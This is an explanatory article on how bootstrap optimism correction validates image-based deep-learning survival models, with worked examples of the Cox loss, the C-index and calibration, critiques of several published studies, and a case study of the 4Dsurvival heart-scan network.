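# Bootstrap validation of image-based deep-learning prognostic models, and why it should come before external testing

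## What an image-based prognostic model is and how its accuracy is measured

A prognostic model estimates how likely a patient is to suffer an event such as death, a heart attack or the return of a tumour within a stated period. Doctors use the estimate to decide whom to treat, how intensively, and how soon to see the patient again. Older models combine a few measurements, such as age and blood pressure, in a published formula. Image-based models work from a medical image, such as an MRI scan of the heart, a CT scan of the chest or a photographed slice of tumour. Recent image-based models use a neural network, a program with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers set by training on examples, to turn the image into a risk estimate.

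Such a model usually looks more accurate on the patients who supplied its training data than on other patients. Developers can estimate the difference without data from new patients by bootstrapping, which means retraining the model many times on resampled sets of the patients they already have.

A prognostic model predicts a future outcome, whereas a diagnostic model detects a condition that is already present, such as a lung tumour that a biopsy can confirm the same week. Developers of prognostic models therefore need follow-up data, as *Why did European Radiology reject my radiomic biomarker paper?* explains. Many deep-learning tools in radiology are diagnostic because their data link scans to findings from the same moment, according to *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research*. Prognostic data are scarcer. A hospital may need years to learn which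 of its heart patients died, and often only a minority of them will have.

### From scan to risk

A film of a beating heart holds hundreds of thousands of pixel values, far more than a risk formula can use directly, so developers first use a network to compress it. In *CinE caRdiac magneTic resonAnce to predIct veNTricular arrhYthmia (CERTAINTY)*, a study of heart scans, the researchers cropped each film to a square of 128 by 128 pixels around the heart. Without using patient outcomes, they trained one network to compress the film into a much shorter list of numbers, a "fingerprint", from which it could rebuild the original. A second network then used the fingerprint to produce one risk score between 0 and 1. The researchers retrained this second network for each outcome: dangerous heart rhythms, death from heart failure, and death from any cause.

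Other networks learn to compress their input and predict risk together. *Deep learning cardiac motion analysis for human survival prediction* (Bello, Dawes and colleagues, 2018) presents one such network, 4Dsurvival, which takes in 11,514 numbers per patient.

### Follow-up, censoring and the Cox loss

To train any of these networks, developers must know what happened to each patient. Follow-up time runs from the scan to the event or, if there was no event, to the last date the patient was known to be event-free. Patients without a recorded event are censored. Some are still alive when the study closes, and others move away or stop attending. Bello and colleagues also censored patients on the day they had surgery. Often most patients are censored. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite a 23-year prostate cancer study in which roughly 68 to 80% of the men did not die of the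 disease and so counted as censored.

A censored patient's outcome is only partly known. For example, someone who left a study after 20 months survived at least that long. Counting censored patients as survivors hides any later deaths, while dropping them makes the event look more common than it is, because it removes people who had not had the event when last observed. Eight of the 25 studies in *Systematic review of prognostic models in Parkinson's disease* dropped them. The usual training methods for image networks can't handle censoring, because classification needs a yes or no for every patient and regression needs an exact time. *Image-based Survival Analysis for Lung Cancer Patients using CNNs* (2018) gives this as one reason why survival prediction from images had lagged behind other medical imaging.

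The common remedy is to train the model to minimize the Cox loss, named after the statistician David Cox. This loss compares the score of each patient who had the event with the scores of everyone still under observation when the event occurred (*Mini-batch Estimation for Deep Cox Models*, 2024). The scores are relative, so a patient with a score of 4 has, at any moment, four times the risk of a patient with a score of 1.

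| Patient | Risk score from the network | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | died at month 6 |
| Cara | 2 | left the study alive at month 10 |
| Ben | 4 | died at month 14 |
| Dev | 1 | died at month 30 |

When Ann died, all four patients were under observation. Their scores add up to 10 and hers is 3, so the network assigned her 30% of the group's risk. When Ben died at month 14, only he and Dev were still under observation, and Ben's share was 4 out of 5, or 80%. Dev was the only one left when he died at month 30, so his share was 100%. The loss is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of these shares, 1.204 + 0.223 + 0 = 1.427. If training raised Ann's score from 3 to 6, her share would rise to 6 out of 13 and the loss would fall to about 1.00. Cara had no event, but her 2 points were in the total when Ann died, so a higher score for Cara would have increased the loss.

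The calculation assumes that patients leave the study for reasons unrelated to their risk. This holds for a patient who moves for a new job, but not for one who stops attending because she is too ill. Surgery is a doubtful case because surgeons choose whom to operate on partly by prognosis. Using simulated data, Lillelund and colleagues showed that when censoring depends on the event itself, the usual accuracy measures become inaccurate and can even improve while the model gets worse.

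### Ranking: the C-index

The C-index is the share of comparable patient pairs in which the patient with the higher predicted risk has the event first. A pair is comparable if the records show which patient had the event first. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For a yes-or-no outcome without censoring, the C-index equals the area under the ROC curve, which many papers report as the AUC.

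Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev make six pairs. Ann's three pairs are comparable because she died before anyone else had died or left the study. Ben and Dev are also comparable. Cara can't be compared with Ben or Dev because there is no news of her after month 10, and she may have died before or after either of them. The network ordered three of the four comparable pairs correctly. It got Ann and Ben wrong because it gave Ben the higher score, but Ann died first. The C-index is 3/4, or 0.75.

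Cara's missing pairs could have raised or lowered that figure. If she had stayed in the study and died at month 12, all six pairs would count and four would be correct, for a C-index of 0.67. If she had died at month 20, five of the six would be correct, for 0.83. A variant called Uno's C-index gives extra weight to some of the observed pairs to make up for those that can't be compared because of censoring.

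### The risks themselves: calibration and the Brier score

The C-index depends only on the order of the predictions, so multiplying every score in the table by ten leaves it at 0.75. But a patient who is told that her risk is 30% needs that number to be right. Calibration describes this kind of accuracy, the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30% should have the event.

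Suppose that 300 patients fall into three groups of 100, and that two invented models both put every patient in the right group.

| Group | Deaths within two years | Risk predicted by Model A | Risk predicted by Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 of 100 | 20% | 6% |
| Middle | 50 of 100 | 50% | 50% |
| High | 80 of 100 | 80% | 94% |

The models rank the patients identically, so they have the same C-index (0.77, if tied pairs count as half). Only Model A's predicted risks are right. A doctor who used Model B and gave a treatment only to patients with a predicted risk above 10% would treat nobody in the low group, where 20 people will die.

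The calibration slope detects this kind of error. Statisticians calculate it by fitting a line that relates observed outcomes to predicted risks, with the risks on a log-odds scale. A slope of 1 means the predictions have the right spread, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. Model B's slope is 0.5. When the actual risk is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, Model B gives odds of 1 to 16, which is twice as far from even odds on the log scale.

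A model that consistently underestimates risk can still have a calibration slope close to 1. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) examined ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. Its AUC of 0.91 and slope of 0.93 were both good, but there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted. They also point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged.

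The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one number. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for an event, 0 for none), so lower is better. Model A scores 0.190, Model B scores 0.203, and a forecast of 50% for everyone scores 0.25. A uniform forecast can score much lower when events are rarer. If 10% of patients have the event, predicting 10% for all of them scores 0.09, so a Brier score means little on its own. The score also needs a correction for censoring, usually by weighting the patients whose status is known.

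Errors in calibration change who gets treated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a test of two formulas for ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million British patients. The AUCs were almost equal, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham score. At the usual threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while Framingham, which overestimated risk, would have selected 206.

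Networks trained with the Cox loss need particular care here, because that loss also depends only on relative scores. Multiplying all four scores in the first table by ten changes none of the shares. Developers must estimate a baseline risk separately to turn the scores into probabilities, and many never check those probabilities. When Lillelund and colleagues reviewed 92 survival papers from 2023 to 2025, about 72% used measures that did not fit their stated aims, and most relied on ranking alone. Even a model with a high C-index can give inaccurate probabilities. In *The C-index illusion*, da Silva and Alvares (2026) rebuilt a published model of hard-drive failure with a reported C-index of 0.958 and found that drives failed more often than it predicted at one, two and three years.

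### Overfitting

A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in the training data that do not hold for other patients. For example, if several of the patients who died early happened to move during the scan, the model can learn to treat blur as a sign of death. On new patients, the C-index then drops and the calibration slope falls below 1. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* retested four COVID-19 models in low- and middle-income countries and found slopes of 0.85, 0.79, 0.55 and 0.37.

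Even a small model overfits when there are few patients. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) used records of 20,207 trauma patients to predict death within 28 days from 14 inputs, ten of which were pure noise. They drew 500 samples at each of several sizes, from 200 to 10,000 patients, fitted the model to each sample and measured its C-index on that same sample. The model fitted to all the records had a C-index of 0.815. In the small samples, the C-index ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and averaged well above 0.815.

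Image networks are at much greater risk of overfitting. 4Dsurvival had 302 patients, 85 of whom died, which makes about 38 inputs for every patient and 135 for every death. With more inputs than patients, even a simple weighted sum can usually reproduce any list of outcomes exactly, including a random one. Developers compress the input and penalise complicated solutions during training, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Cohorts of this size are common. *U-survival for prognostic prediction of disease progression and mortality*, which covers a chest-CT network for COVID-19, had 383 patients, and *Deep learning-based prediction of major arrhythmic events in dilated cardiomyopathy* had 154. None of the studies in *AI in Cancer Prognosis*, a review of models that combine tissue images with molecular data, justified its sample size. A perfect result from few cases ought to raise suspicion.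 *Early Detection of Glottic Cancer Through Machine Learning and Acoustic Voice Analysis* describes a network for voice recordings that reached 100% accuracy with only 30 cancer cases, which the reviewers put down to memorisation.

### Whose patients the accuracy comes from

The development cohort is the set of patients whose data the developers used to build the model. Building includes tuning, which means choosing the settings that are fixed before training, such as the size of the network or the learning rate (how much each training step changes the network's numbers). In the 154-patient heart study, the researchers trained the model on 76 patients, used 32 to choose settings and kept 46 for testing.

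Internal validation estimates how well a model will perform on new patients from the same population, using only the development cohort. Developers can hold some patients back, rotate the held-back group (cross-validation) or bootstrap. The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis* (TRIPOD) calls for some form of internal validation in every study that develops a new model. External validation tests the finished, unchanged model on patients from another place, period or population. A new model also has to improve on the established risk score, a published clinical formula that doctors already use to estimate the same risk as the model, such as the ASCVD score for heart attack and stroke.

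Many image-based models have had no external validation. In *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of work on an eye cancer, the prognostic studies reported high internal accuracy but did little or no external testing. Until a model is tested on other patients, readers have only figures from the development cohort and must decide which to believe. The apparent performance is measured on the training patients and is too high by an amount called optimism. The other figures come from internal validation and are usually lower.

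## Optimism and how bootstrapping corrects for it

Optimism is a model's apparent performance, measured on its training data, minus its performance on new patients from the same population. For example, if a network has a C-index of 0.84 on its 300 training patients but would have a C-index of 0.76 on new patients from that population, its optimism is 0.08. For the Brier score, where lower is better, the apparent score is too low, so the optimism is negative and subtracting it raises the score.

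Developers can measure the 0.84 but not the 0.76. Bootstrapping estimates the gap between them from the development cohort alone.

### Where the method comes from

Statisticians studied optimism long before image networks existed. Efron (1983), in *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule*, examined how to use the original data to estimate how often a rule would misclassify future cases. Cross-validation gives a nearly unbiased estimate. Efron related it to a bootstrap estimate and looked for alternatives that would do better in small samples. Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, attributed the bias to using the same cases to fit and check the model.

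In *Multivariable prognostic models* (1996), Harrell, Lee and Mark applied such checks to clinical prediction. Their methods cover binary outcomes and censored follow-up data, and their example is a Cox model of survival in prostate cancer. They advised developers to check both ranking and calibration, by bootstrapping or cross-validation, before using the predictions on new data. Most clinical studies that bootstrap now use Harrell's version of the correction.

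In 2001, Steyerberg, Harrell and colleagues compared this correction with alternatives on ordinary logistic regression, a standard model for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. According to *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods* (Iba, Shinozaki and colleagues, 2020), they found that the bootstrap methods performed similarly in fairly large samples, and that splitting a cohort once into training and test parts gives a relatively imprecise estimate.

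### The procedure

A bootstrap sample contains as many patients as the development cohort, drawn with replacement, so the same patient can be drawn more than once. From a cohort of Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev, four draws might give Ben, Ann, Ben and Dev, so that Ben counts twice and Cara is missing. In a cohort of n patients, each patient has a (1 − 1/n)ⁿ chance of never being drawn. This is close to 37% in any cohort of more than a few dozen, so about 37% of patients are left out of each sample, or "out-of-bag".

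Harrell's correction has seven steps:

1. Build the model on the whole development cohort and measure its performance there. This is the apparent performance.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample from the cohort.
3. Repeat the whole model-building procedure on the bootstrap sample. This refitting produces a new model.
4. Measure the new model's performance on its own bootstrap sample.
5. Measure the new model's performance on the original cohort.
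6. Subtract the result of step 5 from the result of step 4.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 many times, average the differences, and subtract that average from the apparent performance.

With B bootstrap samples, the formula is:

corrected performance = apparent performance − (1/B) × Σ (performance on bootstrap sample b − performance on original cohort b)

The sum runs over all samples from b = 1 to B. The table below uses invented numbers for a network with an apparent C-index of 0.84 and only four bootstrap samples.

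| Bootstrap sample | Refitted model's C-index on its own sample | Same model's C-index on the original cohort | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.855 | 0.785 | 0.07 |

The estimated optimism is 0.07, so the corrected C-index is 0.84 − 0.07 = 0.77. The developers then discard the four refitted models. Doctors would still use the network from step 1, but its reported accuracy is now lower.

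Four bootstrap samples are too few. The differences in the table range from 0.04 to 0.11, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so their average could easily be off by 0.016. With 1,000 samples, that error shrinks to about 0.001. Published studies commonly use 500 to 2,000.

### Why the difference stands in for optimism

Optimism is the difference between a model's score on the cohort and its score in the population. The population score can't be observed, so the bootstrap treats the cohort as the population and samples drawn from it as cohorts, which makes both scores measurable.

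| | The real problem | The bootstrap copy |
|---|---|---|
| The model learns from | the cohort | the bootstrap sample |
| Score on the patients it learned from | apparent performance | step 4 |
| Score on the population those patients came from | unknown | step 5, on the original cohort |

Suppose that 12 patients in a cohort have blurred scans and that four of them (33%) died early. By chance, one bootstrap sample includes the four who died seven times in total and the other eight only three times, so 70% of its blurred scans belong to patients who died early. The refitted network learns to associate blur strongly with early death, which raises its score on the bootstrap sample but lowers it on the original cohort. The original network may have learned chance patterns from the cohort in the same way, and the drop from step 4 to step 5 estimates how much they inflated its score.

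Correcting for optimism can change a conclusion about whether extra predictors improve a model. Takano, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models*, used data from 2,188 participants in GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving treatments for heart attack. Of these participants, 135 died within 30 days. A logistic regression with eight predictors had an apparent AUC of 0.819, and one with 17 predictors had 0.832. After correction, the AUCs were 0.809 and 0.811, so nearly all of the apparent 0.013 gain from the nine extra predictors was optimism.

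The method relies on two assumptions. The first is that the cohort resembles the population, because the cohort takes its place in step 5. If the hospital scans only its sickest patients, the corrected figure applies to equally sick patients. The second is that the procedure overfits a bootstrap sample about as badly as it overfits the cohort. This assumption is weaker because each bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original patients, so step 5 scores the refitted model partly on patients it was trained on. This does little harm for regression models with enough data, but it can make the correction far too small for networks that memorise their training patients.

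### What developers must repeat in every sample

Refitting must repeat every step in which the cohort's data influenced the model, especially those that used the outcomes. For an image model, that means choosing the image features, tuning the settings and training the network. If developers tried three network designs and kept the best, they must try all three again in each bootstrap sample.

Leaving a modelling step out of the bootstrap hides the optimism that step created. Suppose a team tests 1,000 image features against survival, keeps the best five and then bootstraps only the final regression on those five. Some of the five looked predictive by chance in this cohort. Because each bootstrap sample is drawn from the same patients, those features look predictive there too, and again on the original cohort in step 5. The difference in performance is therefore small even if the five features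 have no predictive value in other patients.

Data preparation matters too. Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues (2024), in *Combining missing data imputation and internal validation in clinical risk prediction models*, recommend drawing each bootstrap sample first, then filling in missing values separately within it. A filled-in value depends on other patients' records, so filling in first lets information about the original cohort into every sample. Their worked example used simulated data patterned on a breast cancer cohort, with 11 predictors that the original study had chosen in advance. Correcting for optimism lowered the AUC only from 0.722 to 0.717, a small drop that is plausible for a model with few inputs and plenty of events.

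Several recent papers report figures from a partial procedure, and their near-zero optimism needs a closer look.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An interpretable 18F-FDG PET/CT-based radiomics model for predicting sub-3cm solitary adrenal metastases*, built a diagnostic model from PET/CT scans of 177 cancer patients. They started with 1,781 features from each type of image and ended with four. They describe applying the model to 1,000 bootstrap samples but don't mention retraining it. They estimated the optimism at 0.003 and the corrected AUC at 0.919.

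If nobody retrains the model, the estimated optimism must be close to zero, because a fixed model scores a little higher on some bootstrap samples and a little lower on others, and the average is almost exactly its score on the cohort. Even a network that had memorised every patient would have a C-index of 1 on the cohort and on every bootstrap sample, so its estimated optimism would be exactly 0. Feng and colleagues' own figures suggest that the optimism is larger than 0.003. Cross-validation within the 124 training patients gave an average AUC of 0.874, compared with 0.927 when they scored the model on all of those patients. The AUC on their 53 test patients was 0.915, but with a confidence interval from 0.834 to 0.997.

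Holding only part of the model fixed has a similar but milder effect. In *Transcriptomic and Single-Nucleus Characterization of a Tumor Microenvironment-Associated Four-Gene Score*, Fu, Gao and colleagues (2026) developed a survival score from gene activity in 46 oesophageal tumours, using four genes selected from 879 candidates. The score had an apparent C-index of 0.837, which fell to 0.769 after they repeated the selection and tuning in each of 1,000 bootstrap samples. The selection was also unstable, with one of the four genes reappearing in 71% of the samples and another in only 5%.

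Fu and colleagues then combined the finished score with age and tumour stage and bootstrapped that model with the score held fixed, which gave a corrected C-index of 0.831. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.769 because the two models have different inputs, but Fu and colleagues note that the 0.831 does not correct for the selection of genes. Later results suggest that even 0.769 was too high. A stricter check by cross-validation gave a median of 0.589, and the score's C-index was close to 0.50 in two outside cohorts of 44 and 53 patients. Those cohorts differed in treatment and laboratory method, which may explain part of the drop.

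Developers are most tempted to leave tuning out of the bootstrap, because repeating it multiplies the computing time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding early lung adenocarcinoma progression by single-cell and spatial transcriptomics*, refitted their survival model on 1,000 bootstrap samples but kept its settings fixed. The bootstrap still found substantial optimism, lowering the C-index from 0.958 to 0.856. In two outside cohorts, the model's C-index was 0.792 and 0.702. However, the team had chosen its algorithm from many candidates by comparing average C-indices across all three cohorts, including the two outside ones, and the bootstrap did not repeat this selection.

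Wang and colleagues took the corrected figure as evidence of "genuine generalizability" because it was close to what they gave as the mean for the outside cohorts, about 0.82. But 0.82 is the average of all three cohorts, including the 0.958 from the training data. The two outside cohorts average 0.747, 0.11 below the corrected figure.

### When an image encoder can stay frozen

Retraining a large image network 1,000 times takes a lot of computing and is sometimes unnecessary. Many image models begin with an encoder, the part of the network that turns a picture into a list of numbers. If the encoder learned nothing from the development cohort, developers may leave it frozen, meaning unchanged, in every bootstrap sample. Like a blood test designed by another laboratory, such an encoder may work well or badly, but it works no better for the development patients than for new ones.

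In *Discharge AI-ECG-Derived Age and Incidence of Cardiac Allograft Vasculopathy at 3 Years*, Muniz, Khand and colleagues (2026) used a network that estimates the age of a heart from an electrocardiogram. They applied it to 50 heart transplant recipients without changing it, since other researchers had already trained and validated it. They subtracted each patient's real age from the estimate and tested whether the difference predicted death or disease of the transplanted heart's arteries. The C-index was 0.692 both before and after correction for optimism.

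The optimism estimate of zero is legitimate here but carries little information. Almost nothing could overfit, because the network was not trained on these 50 patients and a refitted Cox model with a single predictor always ranks patients in the same order, unless an unusual sample reverses the direction of the effect. The 0.692 is still unreliable, since only 16 patients had an event and the confidence interval for the AUC at three years ran from 0.550 to 0.857. The estimate also doesn't account for choices the researchers made after seeing the data, such as the cut-off of −3 years that they identified as optimal and labelled exploratory.

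An encoder is no longer exempt from retraining in each bootstrap sample if developers adjust its weights using the cohort. *Deep-learning-driven optical coherence tomography analysis for cardiovascular outcome prediction* (Hamana, Nishimori and colleagues, 2024) started with encoder weights learned from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, then trained the model on survival data from heart patients. To bootstrap a model like this, developers would return to the ImageNet weights in every sample and retrain from there. If they had tried several ready-made encoders and kept the one that worked best on their patients, they would also repeat that choice in every sample, because it used the outcomes.

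An encoder trained without outcomes can still contribute to optimism. Such an encoder, like the one that compressed heart films into "fingerprints" in the CERTAINTY study, can't learn which patients died. But if its training images come from the development cohort, it may represent those patients more accurately than new ones. Developers can avoid this problem by training the encoder on scans from other patients. Otherwise, they should retrain it in each bootstrap sample.

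### Resample patients, not images

One patient often contributes many images, such as the slices of a CT scan or scans from follow-up visits. The bootstrap has to sample patients and include all the images from each one drawn.

Drawing single images instead of patients would invalidate the estimate. A patient with one image has a 37% chance of being absent from a bootstrap sample, but if every patient has 10 images, the chance that all 10 are missing is about 0.005%. The refitted network would therefore have seen practically every patient in the original cohort, and its score in step 5 would stay high for that reason alone. Hamana and colleagues fed their network 50 slices per patient at each pass through the data, so if slices were drawn singly, the chance of a patient being left out would be negligible.

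Images from one patient also carry much less information than the same number of images from different people. In one part of their study, Fu and colleagues had 16,127 cell nuclei from nine patients, and they ran no statistical tests on them because nuclei from the same patient are not independent. In another dataset, where some patients had given more than one sample, they averaged each patient's results first.

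A bootstrap sample can include the same patient more than once. If developers split the sample into a training part and a tuning part, they have to put every copy of a patient in the same part. Otherwise, the network will be tuned on patients it was trained on.

### How well the correction works in simulations

The true C-index is unknown in real cohorts, so Iba and colleagues used simulated patients to check the corrected estimates. They generated patients whose traits, such as age, weight and smoking, were distributed as in the GUSTO-I data, and calculated each patient's risk of death from a logistic formula fixed in advance. For every model they built, they measured the true C-index on 500,000 further artificial patients and compared it with the corrected estimate.

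They varied the number of predictors (8 or 17), the strength of the predictors' effects (two versions), the share of patients who died (from 6.25% to 50%), and the number of events per predictor (3, 5, 10, 20 or 40). This made 80 scenarios, with 2,000 simulated cohorts in each. The smallest cohorts had 48 patients, 24 of whom died on average, and the largest had 10,880. For every model, they drew 2,000 bootstrap samples and repeated all selection and tuning in each one.

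With about 10 or more events per predictor, Harrell's correction worked well. With 3 or 5, the corrected C-index was usually still too high. The error was worst when half the patients died, because the cohorts were then smallest. With eight predictors, it reached 0.03 to 0.04, where the true C-index was only 0.65 to 0.70. When 6.25% died, the same number of events came from eight times as many patients, and five events per predictor were enough for a nearly unbiased estimate. The uncorrected C-index was too high in every scenario. The .632 and .632+ bootstraps, which give extra weight to out-of-bag patients, also had errors in small samples.

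Iba and colleagues tested only regression models, with as few as three events per predictor, and the correction still left some optimism in those. Image models such as 4Dsurvival, which has 135 inputs for every death, are far outside that range. Counting inputs is a crude measure for a network, since neighbouring inputs are strongly related, but these results give no reason to expect a smaller error from a network with a few dozen events.

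### Resampling a test set is a different procedure

Imaging papers often report "1,000 bootstrap iterations" that were used to calculate a confidence interval, not to correct for optimism. Hamana and colleagues divided 418 patients into 334 for training and tuning and 84 for testing. Their finished model had a C-index of 0.796 on the test patients. To get a confidence interval, they drew 1,000 bootstrap samples and recalculated the C-index in each, without retraining the model.

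This interval shows how much the 0.796 depends on which patients happened to be in the test set. At the cohort's overall event rate of 14.4%, only about 12 of the 84 would have had an event, so that dependence may be strong. The interval does not measure optimism, or how much the network would have changed if it had been trained on a different 334 patients.

| What the paper calls bootstrapping | Which patients are resampled | Retraining | What the result describes |
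|---|---|---|---|
| Harrell's correction | development cohort | the whole procedure, in every sample | how much the procedure overfits |
| Interval for a finished model | test patients | none | how far the score depends on the choice of test patients |
| Finished model applied to resampled training patients | development cohort | none | nothing about overfitting, as the difference is always near zero |

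A reader can usually tell which method a paper used by looking for "refit" or "retrain" in the methods section. A test set that played no part in training or tuning gives an unbiased estimate without correction, but it leaves fewer patients for training. Hamana and colleagues held out a fifth of their patients, whereas Harrell's correction lets the final model train on every patient.

### A confidence interval for the corrected figure

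A corrected C-index of 0.77 is an estimate from a limited number of patients, so it needs its own confidence interval. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95 of 100 repeated studies, a property called coverage.

Noma, Shinozaki and colleagues (2020) report in *Confidence intervals of prediction accuracy measures for multivariable prediction models* that even papers in leading medical journals usually gave a corrected C-index with a confidence interval calculated around the uncorrected one. In 56 simulated GUSTO-I scenarios, with 1 to 40 events per predictor, these intervals contained the true C-index much less often than they should have. The problem was worst with few events or many predictors.

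Noma and colleagues proposed two replacements. The location-shifted interval takes the spread of the refitted models' scores on their own bootstrap samples and shifts it by the estimated optimism, which requires no extra training. Its coverage was good with 20 or more events per predictor and acceptable with 10, but too low below that. The two-stage interval repeats the entire correction, including its bootstrapping, on every bootstrap sample. Its coverage was close to 95% except with one event per predictor. On the real GUSTO-I data, it took 2,000 × 2,000, or 4 million, model fits. That is feasible for logistic regression, but would take 76 years on a single processor for a network that trains in ten minutes.

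Takano and colleagues found a further problem, which concerns what the interval is meant to describe. There are two candidates:

- the performance of this model, with the exact weights it now has, on future patients
- the average performance of the procedure, if many teams each collected a cohort of the same size and built a model in the same way

A hospital about to use a model needs to know how well that particular model performs. Harrell's corrected figure can estimate either this or the average performance of models built by the same procedure, but its likely error differs between the two. Takano and colleagues showed mathematically that the two-stage and location-shifted intervals capture the error in estimating the average.

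The distinction matters little for the C-index once there are enough events. In the GUSTO-I model with 17 predictors, the two-stage interval ran from 0.783 to 0.856, and the interval that Takano and colleagues designed for this model's performance ran from 0.776 to 0.848. For calibration, the two intervals differ widely.

| Calibration slope, 17-predictor GUSTO-I model | Estimate | 95% interval |
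|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1.000 | 1.000 to 1.000 |
| Location-shifted | 0.901 | 0.901 to 0.901 |
| Two-stage | 0.901 | 0.877 to 0.924 |
| New nested interval | 0.901 | 0.755 to 1.053 |

The location-shifted interval has zero width because an ordinary logistic regression always has a calibration slope of exactly 1 on its own training data. Fitting already chooses the spread of predictions that suits those data best, so every refitted model has a slope of 1 on its own bootstrap sample. Shifting these identical values down gives an interval that contains only 0.901.

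The two-stage interval fails for a related reason. It measures how much the corrected slope would vary between cohorts, but the corrected slope is an average over many refitted models and varies little. Suppose 100 teams each collect 2,188 patients and follow the same procedure. The average slope of their models might be 0.90, and every team could estimate that average closely. One team's model might still have a true slope of 0.78 and another's 1.03, and neither team could tell from its own data which it had. The interval is therefore much too narrow for any one model, though it is reasonable for the average.

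The nested interval includes 1, so the data don't establish whether this model's predictions are too extreme. The two-stage interval excludes 1, which would lead a reader to conclude that they certainly are.

Takano and colleagues checked this in 70 simulated scenarios. For calibration measures, the two-stage interval's coverage generally got worse as the cohorts grew. In the 49 scenarios that did not use GUSTO-I data, it fell to between 15% and 20% at 40 events per predictor, instead of the nominal 95%. The location-shifted interval's coverage was near zero at three or more events per predictor. At 40 events per predictor, the new nested interval contained the true calibration slope and intercept in 93.3% to 95.5% of cases.

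The nested interval also bootstraps each bootstrap sample, but with only 100 inner samples for each of 1,000 outer ones. Takano and colleagues offer a shortcut that needs no training beyond Harrell's procedure. It subtracts each sample's difference, rather than the average difference, from the apparent performance. The four invented samples above give 0.84 − 0.08 = 0.76, then 0.80, 0.73 and 0.79. With 1,000 samples, the interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resulting values.

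For a network that takes hours to train, the shortcut is the only practical option, but it is least accurate when there are few events per predictor, which is where it would be most useful for image models. In one set of simulations, its intervals for the AUC were 3.5% narrower than the nested ones at 40 events per predictor, 10% narrower at 10 and 23% narrower at one. The mathematics also assumes logistic regression with fixed predictors and no tuning, penalties or variable selection. Takano and colleagues leave those cases to future work, so an interval from either method is only a rough guide for a neural network.

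## A heart-scan survival model checked by bootstrapping

4Dsurvival, the network with 11,514 inputs per patient, is an early example of Harrell's full correction applied to an image-based neural network. Bello and colleagues, who published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2019, repeated both the tuning and the training in each of 100 bootstrap samples. The correction lowered the C-index from 0.86 to 0.75.

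### The patients

All 302 patients had pulmonary hypertension caused by long-standing blood clots in the lungs. Pulmonary hypertension is high blood pressure in the arteries that carry blood from the heart to the lungs. The right ventricle, the heart chamber that pumps blood into those arteries, has to work against this pressure and can eventually fail. Doctors referred the patients to one London centre, the National Pulmonary Hypertension Service at Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust, between May 2004 and October 2017. Their average age was 63, and 85% were in the two most severe of the four classes that doctors use to grade symptoms.

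By the end of follow-up in November 2017, 85 patients (28%) had died. Median follow-up was 371 days. Three years after their scans, 100 patients were still under observation, and after nine years only 22 were. The network therefore had far more information about early deaths than about late ones.

The London group already had evidence that right ventricular motion predicts survival. In *Machine learning of three-dimensional right ventricular motion enables outcome prediction*, Dawes, De Marvao and colleagues (2017) used a simpler statistical method to find patterns of motion linked to survival in 256 patients. Adding those patterns to the usual clinical and imaging measurements raised the AUC for one-year survival from 0.60 to 0.73. The AUC isn't directly comparable with 4Dsurvival's C-index, which covers the whole follow-up period, but the improvement suggests that detailed motion data can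 help predict survival even without a neural network.

### From a film of the heart to 11,514 numbers

The scanner films the heart in parallel slices, and Bello and colleagues used 20 time points from a single heartbeat. A first network, trained on hand-outlined scans, marked the cavity and wall of each ventricle in every image. Software then fitted these outlines to detailed heart shapes from more than 1,000 high-resolution scans to smooth over the 10 mm gaps between slices, and tracked the heart's movement between time points.

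The result was a mesh of 18,028 points on the right ventricle, each marking the same anatomical location in every patient. Bello and colleagues kept 202 of these points and recorded how far each had moved from its starting position, in three directions, at each of the 19 later moments. That gives 202 × 19 × 3 = 11,514 numbers per patient.

The outlines were good but not perfect. *Artificial intelligence to enhance clinical value across the spectrum of cardiovascular healthcare* (Gill, Karwath and colleagues, 2023) reports a check on 831 healthy people. On a scale from 0 (no overlap with the reference outline) to 1 (complete overlap), the network scored 0.92 for the cavity of the right ventricle and 0.76 for its thin wall.

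The group did all this image processing once, before the bootstrap began. According to *4DSurvival in PH*, the group's working notes, the program that trained and validated the survival network started from a file of finished motion data. Since the processing did not use survival outcomes, leaving it out of the bootstrap probably left little optimism uncorrected. The choice of 202 points was also a modelling decision that the bootstrap did not repeat. The group later tried 101 and 501 points, but the 2018 preprint had already used 202, so those trials can't have determined the choice.

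### An autoencoder with a survival branch

4Dsurvival is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers, called the code, then tries to rebuild the input from that code. In the final version, the 11,514 motion values pass through a layer of 78 units to a code of 13 numbers. The second half of the network has the same layer sizes in reverse order.

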